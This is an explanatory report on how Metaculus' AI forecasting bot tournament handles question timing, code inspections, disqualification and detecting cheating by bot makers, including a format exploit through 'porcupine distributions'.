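If a maker starts the bot manually once a day, at a time unrelated to when questions open, the chance of catching a question that stays open for *w* hours is *w*/24. The bot is practically certain to catch a 24-hour question. It could miss one only if more than 24 hours passed between runs, for example if the maker ran it at 10:00 on Monday, before the question opened at 10:30, and at 10:45 on Tuesday, after it closed. For a 90-minute question, the chance is 1.5/24, or about 6%.

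| Season | How long questions stayed open | Chance that one daily run catches a question | Questions caught over the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 24 hours | almost 100% | almost all |
| Q1 2025 | 1–2 hours for some | 4–8% for those | – |
| Q2 2025 | 2 hours | 8% | about 29 of 348 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.5 hours | 6% | about 19 of 297 |

Metaculus kept the short windows in 2026 but dropped the random timing. In Spring 2026 it opened one question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes, so that bots had to forecast day and night. It is unclear whether the Summer season used the same windows, though Metaculus announced in May that it planned no new question types "or other similar changes".

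Forecasting a whole season by hand is a poor way to cheat. A regular schedule is easier to follow by hand than a random one, since a person can set an alarm, but someone who slept eight hours a night would still miss about a third of the questions. If that person matched the Spring winner's average of 18.9 points on the remaining 198, they would score about 3,740, just short of tenth place.

Short windows do much less to stop a maker who lets a bot run by itself but overrides it on a few questions. The score is logarithmic, so raising a forecast from 50% to 90% on a full-weight question that resolves Yes adds 100 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 59 points. In Spring 2026, 149 points separated first place from second. Three successful changes of that size would have covered the gap, and 90 minutes is plenty of time to make one. The same change loses about 161 points if the question resolves No, so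 it raises the expected score only if the maker would be right at least 73% of the time. A person who has just read decisive news that the bot missed could easily be that confident.

### Checks on winners

The earliest known mention of a code check is in Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025), posted on 16 May. Metaculus named the top three of the ten winning bots "after checking the code and comments of our Q1 winners for rule adherence". It used the same wording for Q2 in August.

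The Metaculus sign-up page for Spring 2026 includes a code inspection condition. The published highlights of the Q3 2024 rules don't mention it, but the full rules may have included it from the start. Either way, Metaculus was checking code by May 2025.

Metaculus has not explained what such a check involves. A staff member might read the whole program, run it, or skim the prompts. It is also unclear whether every winner showed their code. In 2024 a winner could submit a description instead, and if that option still existed in 2025, some checks may have covered only a description and the bot's comments.

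The inspection condition applies to all bot makers, but Metaculus has reported checking only winners. Limiting checks to winners saves a lot of work, and most makers who won nothing had little reason to cheat.

Metaculus pays only after it has verified the winners. For Fall 2025, it promised to pay once all questions had resolved and "some verification of prize winners" was complete. For Spring 2026, the verification included the bot survey. Metaculus expected the last answers by 31 May and aimed to pay in June or July.

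By then the Summer season had begun, on 18 May, and many makers would have been changing their bots for it. To check a Spring winner, staff would need the code the maker used between January and April, ideally every version of it. The published condition doesn't require makers to keep old versions.

### Disqualification and forfeiture

Under its site-wide rules, Metaculus may disqualify a participant if it decides, "in its sole and absolute discretion", that the person has broken the rules or poses a risk to the site or its users. It can do this at any time, including when it announces the final ranking, and it needs only to believe that the person cheated or was ineligible. It can then correct the leaderboard, the list of winners and anything it has told people about their prizes.

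The rules mention no hearing or appeal, and they don't require Metaculus to give reasons. A competitor who suspects a rival can't demand an investigation, since Metaculus may act on a violation "without any obligation to do so" and need not get involved in disputes between users. The site-wide rules also have no clause on recovering a prize after payment, so the checks before payment matter more.

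A winner who followed every contest rule can still lose the prize by sending the identity, tax and bank documents too late. The limit is 180 days from the first notice, but Metaculus may set an earlier deadline for any step, and missing it also ends the claim. A winner who forfeits the prize waives any legal claim to the money, and Metaculus accepts no liability for lost emails. A bot maker who registered with an email address they rarely check could lose several thousand dollars.

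### What the checks can detect

Metaculus has not said how reliable its checks are, so their limits have to be inferred from how the tournament runs. These limits differ for hand-entered forecasts, duplicate entries and changes prompted by open questions.

Staff who inspect a program's code should catch a forecast that the maker wrote into it, such as a line that returns 80% for one named election. They can also find mismatches between the code and the forecasts its account submitted. If the code caps every forecast at 95% but the account once submitted 99%, either the maker changed the code during the season or something else produced that number. Staff could ask for the earlier version.

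A forecast that a person chose and submitted separately is harder to detect. Anyone with the bot's access token can write a few lines of code that submit any forecast and comment through the API, then delete the code. The result would look much like an ordinary submission. An inspector would find no violation in the bot's code and could not be sure whether it had produced every forecast. Running the bot again would not prove it either way, since even a bot that follows the rules can give different forecasts each time.

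Metaculus had a similar problem with its own bots in Q2 2025, when two Metac Bots, one running OpenAI's o3-mini and the other o3-mini-high, mistakenly submitted forecasts from the same account. Metaculus suspected that the slower o3-mini-high had made the last forecast on each question but could not easily confirm it, even though it had written both programs. Proving that a forecast from someone else's account came from a person would presumably be harder.

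The timing of forecasts may offer better clues. Metaculus keeps "per-bot behavior logs", which it combined with the Fall 2025 survey answers, but it has not described their contents or said that it uses them for enforcement. If the logs record when each forecast arrived, they could show that a bot that normally answers within five minutes of a question's opening submitted a second forecast an hour later on a few questions. That would be a reason to ask the bot's maker about it but not proof of a violation, because bots may revise their forecasts.

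Duplicate entries are tempting because luck has a large effect on the ranking. In Spring 2026 the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with 95% confidence intervals typically about 8.5 points wide. Metaculus concluded that none of the ten was clearly better than the others. Someone who secretly entered five near-identical bots under different names would have five chances to rank highly by luck.

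Metaculus asks only winners for identity and bank details. These should expose a person who tries to collect two prizes in their own name, but not one who wins with only one of the five bots or registers a bot in a friend's name. Similar code or forecasts are weak evidence that two bots have the same maker, because many makers start from Metaculus's template, anyone can copy the winning bot from Q2 2025, and bots that use the same model and news service will often agree. AskNews has the names and profiles of makers who renew their free searches. These could help match accounts, but neither company is known to use them for this.

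A change prompted by an open question is probably the hardest violation to prove. A maker can preview a forecast on a private computer, and Metaculus receives nothing until the bot submits it. The finished code shows what the maker changed but not why. For example, a general warning against overconfidence looks the same whether the idea came from a closed question, which the rules allow, or from an open one.

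A dated history of the code would be of limited help, because honest updates would often coincide with open questions. While Metaculus was releasing questions in Spring 2026, one was open for 90 minutes of every two hours, so an honest update made at a random moment in those periods had a 75% chance of coinciding with an open question. In Q2 2025, when each question stayed open for the full two hours, the chance was close to 100%. Staff would need more specific evidence, such as a new instruction about central banks that appeared ten minutes after a question on interest rates opened.

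Records of model use might help Metaculus check that the rules are followed. In early 2025 Metaculus told returning bot makers about a new address for its proxy, a server that relays requests. Bots running on donated credits appear to have reached the models through it. Logs from such a server could show that a bot answered one question six times, using a different prompt each time, before submitting a forecast. It is unknown whether Metaculus keeps such logs, and they would not include makers who pay the model provider directly.

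The short windows also limit this kind of cheating, since a maker has at most 90 minutes to read a forecast, rewrite the prompt and run the bot again. A maker could do this for one question, but doing it all season would be exhausting. Short windows don't limit the cheating if the maker can see the question earlier on Metaculus's main site.

Under a stricter system, makers would submit their programs before the season and Metaculus would run them. This would prevent nearly all manual changes. However, companies would have to hand over code they want to protect, and makers could no longer improve their bots freely during the season. A less demanding option is to ask likely winners for a dated copy of their code at a few random moments. Staff could then compare the copies with the forecasts from the same days, although they could still miss a forecast sent by a separate script.

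### What Metaculus has reported

Metaculus did not name any disqualified bots when it announced the winners of Q4 2024, Q1 2025 and Q2 2025, and there is no known public dispute over whether a bot followed the rules. Metaculus has also not published an inspection report. The public record therefore does not show how often it inspects code or what it finds.

This is not evidence that nobody cheated. The checks could have missed violations, and the rules let Metaculus remove someone before publishing the ranking without telling anyone else. Still, most bot makers may well have been honest, since the prizes are modest for months of work.

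Metaculus has disclosed one way that bot makers raised their scores without forecasting better. Some numeric questions have only whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but Metaculus sometimes launched them in a format that also allowed fractions. A few makers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers and none in between. Metaculus called the resulting spiky graphs "porcupine distributions". People could in principle have done the same, but only by carefully clicking on a screen, so the trick favored bots.

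This broke none of the published rules, and Metaculus reported no penalties. When it found such questions, it converted them to a format that accepts only whole numbers. For Spring 2026, Metaculus also lowered the maximum probability a bot could place on any one narrow slice of a numeric question from 59% to 20%, to match the website's existing limit for people.
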